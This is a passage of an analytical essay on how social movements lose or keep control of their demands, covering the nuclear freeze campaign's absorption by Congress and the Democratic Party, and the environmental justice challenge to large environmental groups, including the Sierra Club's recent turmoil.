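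The freeze had even larger majorities in opinion polls. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* cites an AP/NBC poll from April 1982 in which 74% supported a freeze and 18% opposed it. A *Newsweek* poll a month earlier found 60% in favor, although 43% of respondents had not heard of the campaign. Many people evidently liked the idea without any persuasion from activists.

The AP/NBC poll, however, asked about a freeze that was both bilateral and verifiable, so it assumed what the experts were disputing. People who said yes may still have doubted that the Soviet Union would allow inspections. The Heritage Foundation similarly argued that many voters in the referendums had used a yes-or-no question to express a general hope for less danger. It added that Americans had consistently told pollsters they opposed any agreement that left their country weaker. The results are good evidence that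 voters wanted the arms race to stop, but weaker evidence that they would have accepted a particular treaty.

### The charge of Soviet influence

Opponents called the campaign pro-Soviet even though it proposed a mutual freeze. In October 1982 *Reader's Digest* published Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, which accused Soviet intelligence of manipulating Western peace movements. That month Reagan told veterans' groups that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. On November 11 he said there was "plenty of evidence" that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the movement and keep it going. He mentioned the New York march in particular, but said the overwhelming majority of supporters were sincere.

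Forsberg answered the magazine's allegations in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. The magazine article had noted that the campaign's founding conference took place a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech. She replied that she had published the Call almost a year before that speech. Two Soviet officials did attend the conference, but as invited speakers in a public session, and they urged the Americans to ratify an existing treaty instead. A Quaker official had gone to the first meeting of a pro-Soviet peace group, but he stayed only two hours, to make sure his organization was not involved. She added that the Soviet government had never endorsed a freeze as comprehensive as hers. In October 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a broad freeze at the United Nations, which made that last point harder to claim.

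Official inquiries gave Reagan little support. The House Intelligence Committee had held closed hearings in July 1982, and its chairman said FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence of Soviet control over the freeze movement. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, said the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly", according to Time's *The KGB*. In January 1983, however, the national security adviser, William Clark, sent Reagan a memo with extracts from O'Malley's testimony as proof that the president had been right. The memo, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) folder, includes O'Malley's statement that he did not credit Soviet-linked groups with the large turnout in New York.

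The FBI's fullest report, reprinted in *Young Releases FBI Report* (Congressional Record, 1983), concluded that the Soviets had not achieved "a dominant role" in the movement and did not directly control it. But they had tried to influence it. Members of the American Communist Party and its affiliate, the U.S. Peace Council, sat on the committee that organized the June 12 march and pressed for a protest aimed only at American weapons. The committee compromised on a statement that addressed every nuclear power but made the US government its "primary focus".

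The FBI based some of this on press articles and on the communist groups' own boasts, and those groups had reason to exaggerate. The committee also had an innocent explanation for its statement. The Soviet Union already said it favored a bilateral freeze, so protesters needed to persuade Washington. Even so, the statement departed from the freeze campaign's evenhanded wording and gave opponents some of their best material. More than 100 national organizations sponsored the march, and the campaign could not hold all of them to that wording.

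The accusation does not seem to have made the proposal less popular. Wittner reports that support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, almost the same as in 1982. But those polls measured support for the policy, so they don't show whether people thought worse of the campaigners.

### Too narrow for the left

Some left-wing activists thought the campaign had given up too much to seem respectable. In *Smile and say "Freeze"*, an essay for a newspaper opposed to nuclear power, Darnovsky (1982) mocked the campaign for welcoming former CIA directors and retired admirals while refusing to oppose nuclear power. She called a freeze "disarmament in a vacuum", writing that it would leave the United States with about 25,000 warheads and do nothing about the political and economic system that the weapons protected.

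Darnovsky's best argument came from the campaign against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s. The campaign focused on radioactive fallout and won a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Testing continued underground, and the military was promised more money for accepting the treaty. By then most of the protesters had stopped protesting. Darnovsky expected that people who joined the freeze out of fear, without learning why governments built these weapons, would not stay for the next step either.

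Defenders of the freeze replied that a movement needs an achievable first step and that a shared goal lets many organizations pool their strength, as Wittner argued in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009). An activist who had gone to jail for protesting at a weapons laboratory wrote in Waging Nonviolence that he had at first distrusted the freeze because it seemed more interested in stopping the arms race than in abolishing the weapons, but thirty years later he credited it with changing public opinion. A reader disagreed, saying that the freeze had taught Americans to settle for arms control and pushed unilateral disarmament out of serious debate.

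Darnovsky was partly right about the campaign's staying power, since it had dwindled by the late 1980s. But her alternative would probably have reached far fewer people, because towns that voted for Reagan would have been unlikely to support a movement that also opposed nuclear power and capitalism.

### Too risky for the arms controllers

Defense officials and many arms-control specialists objected to the balance that a freeze would preserve. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would stop the United States from catching up. In the previous ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of intercontinental missile and the United States none. The Soviets also had some 600 intermediate-range missiles that could hit America's allies, and a freeze would prevent NATO from deploying anything comparable. Critics thought a Soviet government with these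 advantages would have no reason to negotiate reductions. The Soviet Union had rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze in 1964 on much the same grounds, saying it would lock in Soviet inferiority.

Freeze supporters answered that the United States had more warheads and bombers and led in cruise missiles, and that each country could already destroy the other many times over. Lowenthal and Freedman also found that each side led on some measures, which fits the campaign's claim of rough parity better than the administration's claim of inferiority. But they noted that Soviet weapons were newer, so American forces would suffer from aging sooner under a freeze. Supporters replied that spare parts could keep old weapons working for decades.

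Other critics accepted that the two sides were roughly equal but still thought this was a bad point at which to freeze their arsenals. Some existing weapons on both sides were vulnerable to attack, and a freeze would block safer replacements. It would not cover air defenses or antisubmarine weapons, so bombers and submarines might gradually become easier to destroy. These critics also expected negotiations to take years, and the SALT II arms treaty, which both countries had signed in 1979, was still waiting for Senate approval. Supporters said that earlier talks had settled many of the details and that a complete ban would need fewer definitions than a partial one.

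Neither side could prove its case, partly because the campaign had never produced an authoritative, detailed version of its proposal. This vagueness helped the coalition grow. Some specialists who doubted that anyone could negotiate a freeze endorsed it anyway, to push Reagan back into arms talks. But supporters had not agreed on what a treaty should contain, so the members of Congress who took up the freeze in 1982 could supply their own terms.

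## When a party takes over the demand: the freeze after 1982

According to Cortright's *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024), the freeze campaign's strategy document warned that entering national politics too early would do more harm than good. But members of Congress took up the freeze in early 1982, and the campaign could hardly stay out of national politics and let them speak for it alone. By the summer of 1984 the freeze was in the Democratic platform, and by the end of that year the campaign was in decline. This is a case of absorption, in which a party or government takes over a movement's demand and its activists, and the movement loses its independent force.

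### From 16 lines to 152

On March 10, 1982, Democratic Senator Edward Kennedy and Republican Senator Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution, and a representative from each party introduced the same text in the House. Forsberg's Call had asked for an "immediate, mutual freeze". The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution described a halt to the arms race as an immediate objective, but left the American and Soviet governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. It was also nonbinding, so members could vote for it without canceling any weapons.

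President Reagan backed a rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, which proposed a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". This would let the United States keep building new missiles until the two sides agreed on cuts. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the argument was now less about whether to freeze than about whether the freeze or the cuts should come first. In August 1982, after heavy lobbying by the White House, the House voted 204 to 202 to put the cuts first, as Reagan wanted.

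Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats in the November elections, and the House took up the resolution again in March 1983. Opponents probably couldn't defeat it this time, so they set out to delay and complicate it. According to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*, the debate took 42 hours over six days, and much of it concerned whether the resolution would bind the president's negotiators, a question on which the resolution's managers gave conflicting answers.

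The amendments left little of the original demand. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the final text allowed the United States to modernize and deploy nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even after that, either side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Another amendment would end the freeze if cuts did not follow within "a reasonable, specified period of time". By Cortright's count, the resolution grew from 16 lines to 152. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told colleagues during the debate that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution".

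The House passed the freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. Democrats had reason to celebrate, but the Republican leader, Bob Michel, also had a case when he declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". The resolution required nothing of anyone, but NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported the vote as a victory for the movement and a defeat for Reagan, and most people would have learned no more about it than that.

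The Republican-controlled Senate refused to go even that far. On October 31 it voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment that Kennedy had attached to a debt ceiling bill. Supporters had expected to lose, but they wanted every senator on record before the election year. Senators who voted against the freeze could point to the build-down, a proposal that in its first form would have retired two old warheads for every new one.

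### Voting for the freeze and for the missile

The MX was a new land-based missile that carried ten warheads, the kind of weapon the freeze was meant to stop. In December 1982, a month after the freeze referendums, the House cut $988 million for building it. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called this the first vote in memory by either house against a nuclear weapon. But on May 24, 1983, 20 days after passing the freeze resolution, the House approved money for the MX by 239 to 186 (The Christian Science Monitor, *House vote shows MX support slipping*, 1983). The totals from the freeze and MX votes mean that at least 82 of the 435 members voted for both.

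These members weren't necessarily hypocritical, since the amended resolution allowed new weapons in the meantime. Some members, including Al Gore, had offered to support the MX if Reagan negotiated more seriously. Cortright says that they in effect "traded the MX for arms control". The bargain pushed the administration toward a more flexible negotiating position, but it also made arms talks an argument for the missile. In March 1985 the House voted 219 to 213 to release money for 21 more MXs. According to the Los Angeles Times article *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*, supporters argued that refusing would weaken American negotiators, who had begun talks in Geneva two weeks earlier.

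The freeze campaign had tried to close this gap. In December 1983 its national conference decided to ask Congress to suspend funding for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Members of Congress could no longer back the campaign's proposal and also vote for the MX missile. According to the National Academies, this reduced the number of freeze supporters in Congress.

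### Reagan adopts the movement's language

In the spring of 1982, the White House had begun to compete with the freeze movement for the support of people who feared nuclear war. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023) describes an interdepartmental group that officials set up to counter the freeze. In its papers, the group recommended that Reagan quickly show he was as worried about nuclear war as other Americans. On April 17 he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters, "I'm with you". Three weeks later he proposed talks on cutting long-range missiles.

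On March 23, 1983, a week after the House opened its debate on the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for defenses that could shoot down incoming missiles. He spoke of "freeing the world from the threat of nuclear war". Santese reads the speech as another attempt to steer the public debate. But it surprised some of Reagan's staff, so it was not simply the group's work. SDI let people who feared nuclear war hope for protection without trusting the Soviet Union or joining a protest.

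None of this made the freeze unpopular, but ordinary people felt less strongly that they had to act because their government would not. News coverage of the campaign also dropped sharply after 1983.

### The 1984 election and the merger

All the major Democratic candidates for president in 1984 endorsed the freeze. The freeze campaign formed a political action committee, Freeze Voter, which sent thousands of volunteers to work for the eventual nominee, Walter Mondale, and for sympathetic congressional candidates. Freeze activists also attended the Democratic convention as delegates. In its platform, the party promised that on Inauguration Day a Democratic president would begin temporary, mutual halts to several kinds of testing and deployment, which were meant to lead to talks on a full freeze. Cortright calls this the party's strongest platform statement ever against the nuclear arms race.

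Mondale lost 49 states in 1984. In 1980, some Massachusetts towns had backed both the freeze and Reagan on the same day, but now the freeze's organizers were asking such voters to choose between the two. Reagan had also made it easier for them to choose him by talking about peace and meeting the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the election. Randy Kehler, the campaign's first coordinator, said the Reagan of 1984 "was quite different from the Ronald Reagan of 1980".

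The historian Henry Maar writes that the defeat did the freeze campaign "irreparable damage". But other disarmament groups kept growing, and several reached their peak membership around 1986. One of them was SANE, which had campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1957. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE to form SANE/Freeze, later renamed Peace Action.

### Did the movement lose, or did it get part of what it wanted?

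The sociologist David Meyer sees the end of the freeze as an example of how American institutions cope with dissent. *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer 1993) and his later writing describe how officials accept a movement's moderate demands and isolate the people who want more. When officials open talks or soften their language, moderate members conclude that the government is dealing with the problem and that protest is no longer worth the effort. Those who remain are fewer and more radical, which makes them easier to ignore. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer adds that presidents have used arms control to manage opposition at home as well as relations abroad.

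Cortright, who ran SANE during these years, and Wittner give a more hopeful account. They argue that public pressure turned Reagan toward arms control before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union in March 1985. The two leaders agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and deep cuts in long-range weapons followed. Wittner quotes Gorbachev as saying in 1988 that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of "various antiwar organizations".

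In both accounts, Reagan responded to the movement. They differ over whether he gave it anything of substance, and the order of events helps to decide between them.

The evidence for the movement's influence is strongest for 1982. Reagan's tone changed within weeks of the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution, and Gorbachev, who was not yet in power, cannot have been the cause. White House papers show that officials planned the change as a response to the freeze. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration had seen the movement as a threat to both the weapons program and Reagan's reelection. Politicians seldom credit protesters with influence, so this admission from an opponent carries some weight.

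Substantive policy changes came more slowly. Military spending kept rising, NATO deployed its new missiles in Europe in 1983, and arms talks stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power. That fits Meyer's account better. The MX is a partial exception, since Congress eventually limited it to 50 missiles instead of the planned 200. Gorbachev had little to do with that limit, but the freeze movement shares the credit with ranchers and the Mormon church, who objected to the plan to base the missiles in Utah and Nevada.

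The treaties are the hardest to credit to the movement. The freeze campaign had faded by the time the two governments signed them, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to want cuts and to flatter Western activists. Reagan may not have needed persuading about the final goal either. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, finds that he sympathized with the hope for a world without nuclear weapons while opposing the freeze. But Secretary of State George Shultz recalled in his memoir that, in the fall of 1983, Reagan told him that if arms control "remains an issue", perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. Reagan evidently had politics in mind, but this is one remembered conversation.

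Meyer does not think the movement failed. He argues that it forced Reagan back to arms control, and that this gave Gorbachev room to pursue his reforms. The two accounts are partly compatible, because winning some concessions can break up a movement.

### What protesters did when their party won

No survey shows who dropped out of the freeze campaign and when, but the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas collected such data on the movement against the Iraq war. In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), they analyzed questionnaires from 5,398 demonstrators at antiwar protests between January 2007 and December 2009. *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a summary from Heaney's university, reports that there were 27 protests, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They also interviewed 40 movement leaders.

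When Barack Obama became president in January 2009, 37% of antiwar demonstrators were Democrats. By November only 19% were, and the share who belonged to third parties had risen from 16% to 34%. The protests were also shrinking, so the number of Democrats must have fallen even more steeply than their share. The largest rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people in 2007 and only hundreds by the end of 2009. Yet American troops were still in Iraq, and Obama was sending more to Afghanistan.

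Heaney and Rojas conclude that Democrats had joined antiwar protests largely because they opposed a Republican president, and left when their party won. Among Democrats, those with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to have attended. In September 2013, when Obama was considering strikes on Syria, the researchers surveyed 227 people at new antiwar rallies and again found that only 19% were Democrats (*Party in the Street*, 2015).

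Heaney and Rojas (2015), in *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, acknowledge that exhaustion and a shortage of money after the financial crisis also led people to leave, though they find that the losses were concentrated among Democrats. The surveys sampled different people at each protest, so they cannot show where the missing Democrats went. Cortright thinks many had moved into lobbying and elections, and he counts Obama's withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 as a partial success for them. Some activists may have made that move, but movement leaders stopped sponsoring lobby days after the Democrats won Congress in 2006, just when lobbying had the best chance of working, according to a passage from the book quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*.

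### Safeguards against absorption

Staying away from parties may not solve this problem. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, a review of Heaney and Rojas's book, compares the antiwar movement with the Tea Party, which was the closest to a party and achieved the most, and Occupy Wall Street, which was the most distant from electoral politics. Three movements are too few to prove much, and the Tea Party also had rich donors. Still, only elected officials can pass a law, and those who sponsor a movement's demand will negotiate its wording.

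Movements have tried several ways to keep some control over their demands. The freeze campaign planned to build a base before entering national politics, but the plan failed because the campaign could not stop politicians from moving first. Sponsors from both parties helped at the start but did not prevent a partisan fight. Mackay found only one clear exception to the party line in the Illinois delegation's 1983 vote.

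Asking for binding votes on money worked better, even though it drove away less committed supporters. SANE and its allies fought the MX missile this way. Lobbyists from many groups met every week in Washington, and when a vote approached, they alerted activists in the districts of undecided members. Representatives who had voted for a vague resolution then heard from constituents about the MX. The coalition lost many votes, but it won often enough to shrink the program.

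Some activists also divided the work, so that lobbyists could compromise while others kept up pressure from outside. In 1986 freeze activists founded American Peace Test to organize civil disobedience at the nuclear test site in Nevada, where police made more than 13,000 arrests between 1985 and 1988. In August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Kennedy and Hatfield proposed a similar measure in the Senate and lost. Congress cut off money for testing in 1992, according to the Kroc Institute, five years after the freeze campaign stopped being a separate organization.

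## Who holds the money, jobs and agenda: the environmental justice challenge

Unlike the freeze campaign, which lost control of its demand to politicians, the large American environmental organizations kept control of their demands. Critics complained that they shared this control with too few people. After the first Earth Day in 1970, Americans of every background supported cleaner air and water, but the staffs and boards of the national groups stayed mostly white and well educated. In the 1980s, activists in Black, Latino and Native American communities began to challenge these groups over whom they hired, whose money they took and which problems they worked on. The activists called their cause environmental justice. They wanted pollution to stop falling most heavily on poor and minority communities, and those communities to have a say in decisions about it.

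### Why support spreads faster than power

People can support a movement by signing a petition or sending $25, but running one takes a job or a board seat, and the people who already have those positions decide who gets the next ones. They tend to hire people they have heard of, and boards often pick new members who can give or raise money, so they can exclude people without intending to. In most organizations, supporters who dislike the result can stop giving, but they cannot vote the leaders out.

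For *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (2014), the environmental sociologist Dorceta Taylor surveyed 191 conservation groups, though not all of them answered every question. Of 97 that described their recruiting, 67 relied on word of mouth at least sometimes. More than half never recruited at colleges that mainly serve minority students. The groups mostly blamed their hiring of so few people of color on a shortage of openings and of minority applicants. People of color supported environmental protection at a higher rate than whites, according to *The Green Insiders' Club*, Taylor's summary of the report, so a lack of sympathy was not the problem.

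### From Earth Day to Warren County

Some Black leaders distrusted the new movement from the start. In 1970 Richard Hatcher, the mayor of Gary, Indiana, complained that concern about the environment was distracting the country from the problems of Black and brown Americans. That same year, the sociologist Nathan Hare argued in his essay *Black Ecology* that white ecologists overlooked the surroundings most Black people lived in, including crowded housing, rats and factory smoke.

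A few Earth Day events did take up such problems. In Albuquerque, some 300 people marched through one of the city's poorest neighborhoods to a sewage plant (Hsu 2020, *As Earth Day turns 50, its origins provide lessons*). Local organizers could do this because Earth Day let them choose their own issues, but the national groups that gained members afterwards set their priorities centrally.

A 1982 protest in Warren County, North Carolina, made environmental justice a national cause. Haulers had illegally dumped oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along the state's roads. The state decided to bury some 6,000 truckloads of contaminated soil in this predominantly Black county, even though its groundwater was close to the surface. Police arrested more than 500 demonstrators. The protest did not stop the burial, but it brought together a national network of people who objected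 to putting toxic sites in minority communities, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

Walter Fauntroy, who represented Washington, D.C., in Congress, was among those arrested. At his request, federal auditors looked at four communities in the Southeast with hazardous waste landfills and reported in 1983 that three had Black majorities. Four landfills were too few to establish a pattern, so the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, which had supported the Warren County protesters, studied the whole country.

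### *Toxic Wastes and Race*

*Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, which the commission published in 1987, compared ZIP codes that contained any of 415 commercial hazardous waste facilities with those that did not. On average, minorities made up 12% of residents in ZIP codes without a facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with several facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. Household income and home values also differed, but race predicted the location of facilities better than either, even after the researchers controlled for region and how urban an area was.

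These findings had two weaknesses. A ZIP code can cover a large area, so its residents may live far from the facility. In 1994 a team at the University of Massachusetts repeated the comparison using census tracts, which are smaller, and found no consistent national difference by race. The 1987 study also could not show whether companies had chosen minority neighborhoods or minorities had moved in later, perhaps because housing near a waste site was cheap.

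Later work supported the commission on both points. A 2007 follow-up measured actual distances and found that people of color made up 56% of residents within three kilometers of a facility, compared with 30% elsewhere. In 2015 Paul Mohai and Robin Saha traced neighborhoods over time and concluded that companies tended to build where minorities already lived in disproportionate numbers.

The study also gave the movement a leader with national standing. In 1993, the study's author, the minister Benjamin Chavis, became head of the NAACP, the country's oldest large civil rights organization (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

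### The letters of 1990

By 1990 the heads of ten large environmental organizations, known as the Group of Ten, were coordinating their work in Washington. The organizations included the Sierra Club, Audubon, the National Wildlife Federation and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). Early that year they received two letters from activists who thought the groups did not represent them. The New Orleans-based Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project joined other groups in condemning the movement's "whiteness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*.

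The second letter came from Albuquerque in March, with about 100 signatures. In it, the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990) told the ten groups to stop operating and raising money in communities of color within 60 days. The groups could resume once leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40% of their entire staff, at every level. The signers also wanted a list of each group's nonwhite employees with their job types, salary ranges and length of service. They set no target for boards, but attributed the lack of people of color among board members and executives to "racist and exclusionary practices".

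The signers also described disputes over land that hiring alone would not have settled. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres the Acoma people considered ancestral land. Audubon and others opposed sheep grazing in two wildlife areas, although a Chicano-run business in a very poor part of the state depended on it. In both cases, conservationists were doing what their members expected, against the interests of people outside their organizations.

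The signers also objected to the ten groups' corporate donors, including Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management. They told the groups that it was "impossible for you to represent us" while the groups answered to such companies.

A later reply from the environmental justice side, published by High Country News, argued that people of color had wanted the big groups to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice, rather than a place in the groups' agenda. A conservation group could hire many more people of color and still refuse to join that struggle.

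### What the ten organizations did

Twenty years later, High Country News asked all ten what had changed, and nine answered. The Sierra Club had hired its first environmental justice organizer in 1992 and now had twelve, recruited from the communities where they worked. NRDC's head had met with the movement's leaders, and NRDC later added environmental justice to its mission. Audubon had opened eight centers in cities. The National Parks Conservation Association, whose staff had been surprised to be seen as a problem, ran a cultural diversity program from 1996 to 2003.

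Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund called the letter "galvanizing" but said the demand to stop operating ignored his group's good relationships in the regions where it worked. A retired president of Friends of the Earth thought the signers had not realized that his organization already emphasized social justice.

The groups reported on themselves, and none said it had reached the 35 to 40% target. Most had added programs and staff for environmental justice, which is easier than changing who runs an organization. Taylor's survey suggests such work was still unusual among conservation groups in general. About 61% of the groups that responded had seldom or never worked with ethnic minority groups in the previous three years.

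### The summit and the executive order

Environmental justice activists also built their own movement. In October 1991 several hundred met in Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit, which Chavis's commission sponsored. They adopted 17 principles, including a right to take part as equal partners at every level of decision-making. The principles also covered safe workplaces, Native sovereignty and opposition to military occupation, a much wider agenda than any of the ten groups had.

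The movement won its most important federal policy in February 1994, when President Bill Clinton signed an executive order on environmental justice. It required federal agencies to identify and address any disproportionate harm their work did to the health or environment of minority and low-income people. The order gave nobody a right to sue an agency that failed to do this. In 2004, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried it out. President Joe Biden added a stronger order in 2023, but President Trump revoked both in January 2025. Activists had won the 1994 order without needing a majority in Congress, which also meant that a later president could cancel it alone.

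### Who works for environmental groups now

Taylor's 2014 report shows that little had changed inside the large organizations since the letters. People of color were about 38% of the US population, but no more than 16% of the staff or board in any of the three types of institution she studied (conservation groups, government agencies and foundations). None of the conservation groups with budgets above $1 million had an ethnic minority president.

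Green 2.0, the watchdog group for which Taylor wrote the report, now publishes yearly figures. The table compares her results with those in Green 2.0's *2023 NGO & Foundation Transparency Report* (2023), with all nonwhite categories combined.

| Share who were people of color | Taylor, 2014 | Green 2.0, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Board members | 4.6% | 32% |
| Senior leaders | about 12% | 27% |
| Staff | 16% at most | 38% |

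The real improvement was probably smaller. Taylor's sample included many small conservation groups, while Green 2.0 relied on 73 organizations that agreed to report, according to Axios' *Anti-DEI efforts apparently hurting environmental sector* (2023). Groups with poor figures have a reason not to report. Taylor later checked 12,054 environmental nonprofits and found that most published no diversity figures, according to the University of Michigan's *New Research Shows a Glaring Lack of Transparency in Environmental Organizations*.

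Organizations that have reported every year since 2017 provide better evidence. Their boards and staffs became more diverse until about 2023. Green 2.0's *2024 Transparency Report* (2024) then recorded the first declines at every level. The share of people of color fell by 9% among full-time staff and 3% on boards (apparently percentage points), returning both to roughly their 2020 or 2021 levels.

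The 2023 figure for full-time staff was within the range that the SouthWest Organizing Project had demanded in 1990, but the figure for senior staff was not. A board seat also does not guarantee influence. One person interviewed for Taylor's study said organizations wanted someone with brown skin on their boards but "don't want my voice to be different".

### How donors steer movements

Donors can shape a movement's agenda no matter who sits on its board. Much of the best research on this concerns the Black civil rights movement. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, examined foundation grants to civil rights groups between the 1950s and 1980. Foundations gave little until mass protest was under way, so they did not create the movement. When they began giving more, most of the money went to moderate organizations with professional staffs,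 such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and little to the groups organizing protests.

Jenkins and Eckert call this channeling. Donors can change a movement without asking anyone to change their views, because the groups they fund can hire more people and outlast the others, and groups that want grants learn to write proposals and avoid embarrassing a foundation. Channeling can help a movement as well as harm it, since someone had to defend the new civil rights laws in court after the marches ended. But lawyers with foundation grants could not replace the mass protest that had produced those laws.

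The political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes more direct pressure in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). In the 1910s and early 1920s, the NAACP's main concern was lynching and mob violence against Black Americans. In the 1920s, needing money, it turned to the Garland Fund, which Charles Garland had endowed with his inheritance. Francis uses letters between the two organizations to show that the fund's directors, mostly white left-wingers, cared more about education and labor and pressed the NAACP toward a legal campaign on schooling. She calls it "movement capture" when funders use their money to influence a civil rights organization's decisions.

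That legal campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation, so many people would say the funders chose well. Francis argues that the funders made the choice, and that Black Americans who feared mob violence more than bad schools might have chosen differently. But the NAACP had its own reasons to look for a new approach after Southern senators blocked its anti-lynching bill in 1922, and it resumed lobbying for such a law in the 1930s. The fund seems to have influenced the organization's priorities without fully determining them.

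Environmental groups faced similar temptations. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club accepted more than $25 million from people in the natural gas industry, mostly from the head of Chesapeake Energy, for its campaign against coal. Gas companies gain when coal plants close. A new executive director, Michael Brune, ended the donations, and the club disclosed them in 2012. The club already opposed coal, so the money may not have changed its views, but it paid for the part of the club's agenda that suited the donors.

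### The Sierra Club's fight over immigration

Members of the Sierra Club elect its board, so they can dispute its agenda more openly than supporters of most environmental groups can. Their longest fight was over immigration. In 1996 the board decided to take no position on how many immigrants the United States should admit. Members who believed population growth was ruining the American environment forced a vote in 1998, and about 60% of those voting chose to stay neutral. In 2004 supporters of lower immigration ran for the board. Their opponents warned of a takeover by outsiders, and the candidates lost heavily in a record turnout.

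Later that year, the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that the investor David Gelbaum had given the club more than $100 million. Gelbaum said he had warned the executive director in the mid-1990s that he would never give another dollar if the club came out against immigration. The members' votes make it hard to argue that he bought the policy, but few of them could have known in 1998 that the club stood to lose a major donor if they voted the other way.

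In 2013 the board moved from neutrality to endorsing a path to citizenship for immigrants without legal status. By then it was treating immigrants as people the movement needed.

### From the Muir statement to the layoffs

In July 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, Brune wrote that the club's founder, John Muir, had made derogatory comments about Black and Indigenous people that drew on racist stereotypes. He promised to spend more on environmental justice and to give people of color more power in the organization. Some members welcomed the statement as overdue. In 2021, Aaron Mair, the first Black president of the club's board, and two other directors replied that it misrepresented Muir.

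Brune resigned in 2021 after outside consultants concluded that the club had tolerated "anger and aggression" from managers. Ben Jealous, a former head of the NAACP, became the club's first executive director of color in 2023. He inherited budget problems, according to Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave*, and cut staff repeatedly. In June 2024, more than 90% of the 330 union members who voted supported a no-confidence resolution against him. A year later, 117 managers wrote to the board that he had given them no strategy. Two former board members defended Jealous, who is Black, saying he was the target of racist misinformation and discrimination. The board put him on leave in July 2025 and dismissed him in August, a decision he disputed.

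The board was divided over money too. That June, it approved a $144 million budget by 10 votes to 5, according to the staff's Progressive Workers Union (2025). The treasurer, the first Native American to serve on the board, voted against it and said the others had sidelined her.

### Did broader aims weaken the club?

In November 2025 the *New York Times* published *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. According to an excerpt from the Society of Environmental Journalists, the investigation reported that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019 and had faced a projected $40 million deficit. The article traced the trouble to the first Trump administration, when the club had plenty of donations and its leaders took up racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened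 To The Sierra Club?* (2025) agreed that the club had caused its own troubles.

This explanation is plausible. Each new cause takes up staff time, gives colleagues more to fight about, and gives some members a reason to leave, including people who care about forests but disagree about policing.

Loren Blackford, who succeeded Jealous, called the article a "hit piece". Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, counted 3.38 million members and supporters, including active email lists. That is about twice what the newspaper's figures imply. She said the club had changed how it counts members and supporters, which made comparisons difficult. The club claimed 2.7 million in 2017, so whether it has grown or shrunk since then depends on whose count is right. None of these totals is a count of dues-paying members.

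Blackford also said that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. She explained that donations had peaked in 2019 because of a fundraising campaign whose multi-year gifts all counted as income when they arrived. That makes the later fall look worse than it was. But her comparison does not appear to adjust for inflation, which raised prices by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2024.

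The timing is inconclusive. Donations peaked while the club was already taking on new causes, which counts against the simplest version of the *Times* account. The club then ran a deficit in 2020, the year of the Muir statement, but that was also the year after an unusually large fundraising campaign. A better test would compare the club with similar groups that kept a narrow agenda, but nobody seems to have published one.

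The complaints from inside the club mostly support other explanations. The union objected to layoffs and to how management treated it, and the managers objected to a lack of direction. But people who thought the club was doing too much social justice work may have left, in which case a staff vote would not include them.

Some of the worst damage came from promising justice work and not delivering it. Robert Bullard, a leading scholar of environmental justice, had worked with the Sierra Club for three decades. In 2024 the club promised to help Black residents of Shiloh, Alabama, whose homes flooded repeatedly after the state widened and raised a nearby highway. Bullard concluded that the club had broken its promise, called for a vote of no confidence in Jealous and cut ties with the club. A group that had never made the promise would have avoided this break, but it probably would never have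 had Bullard's support.

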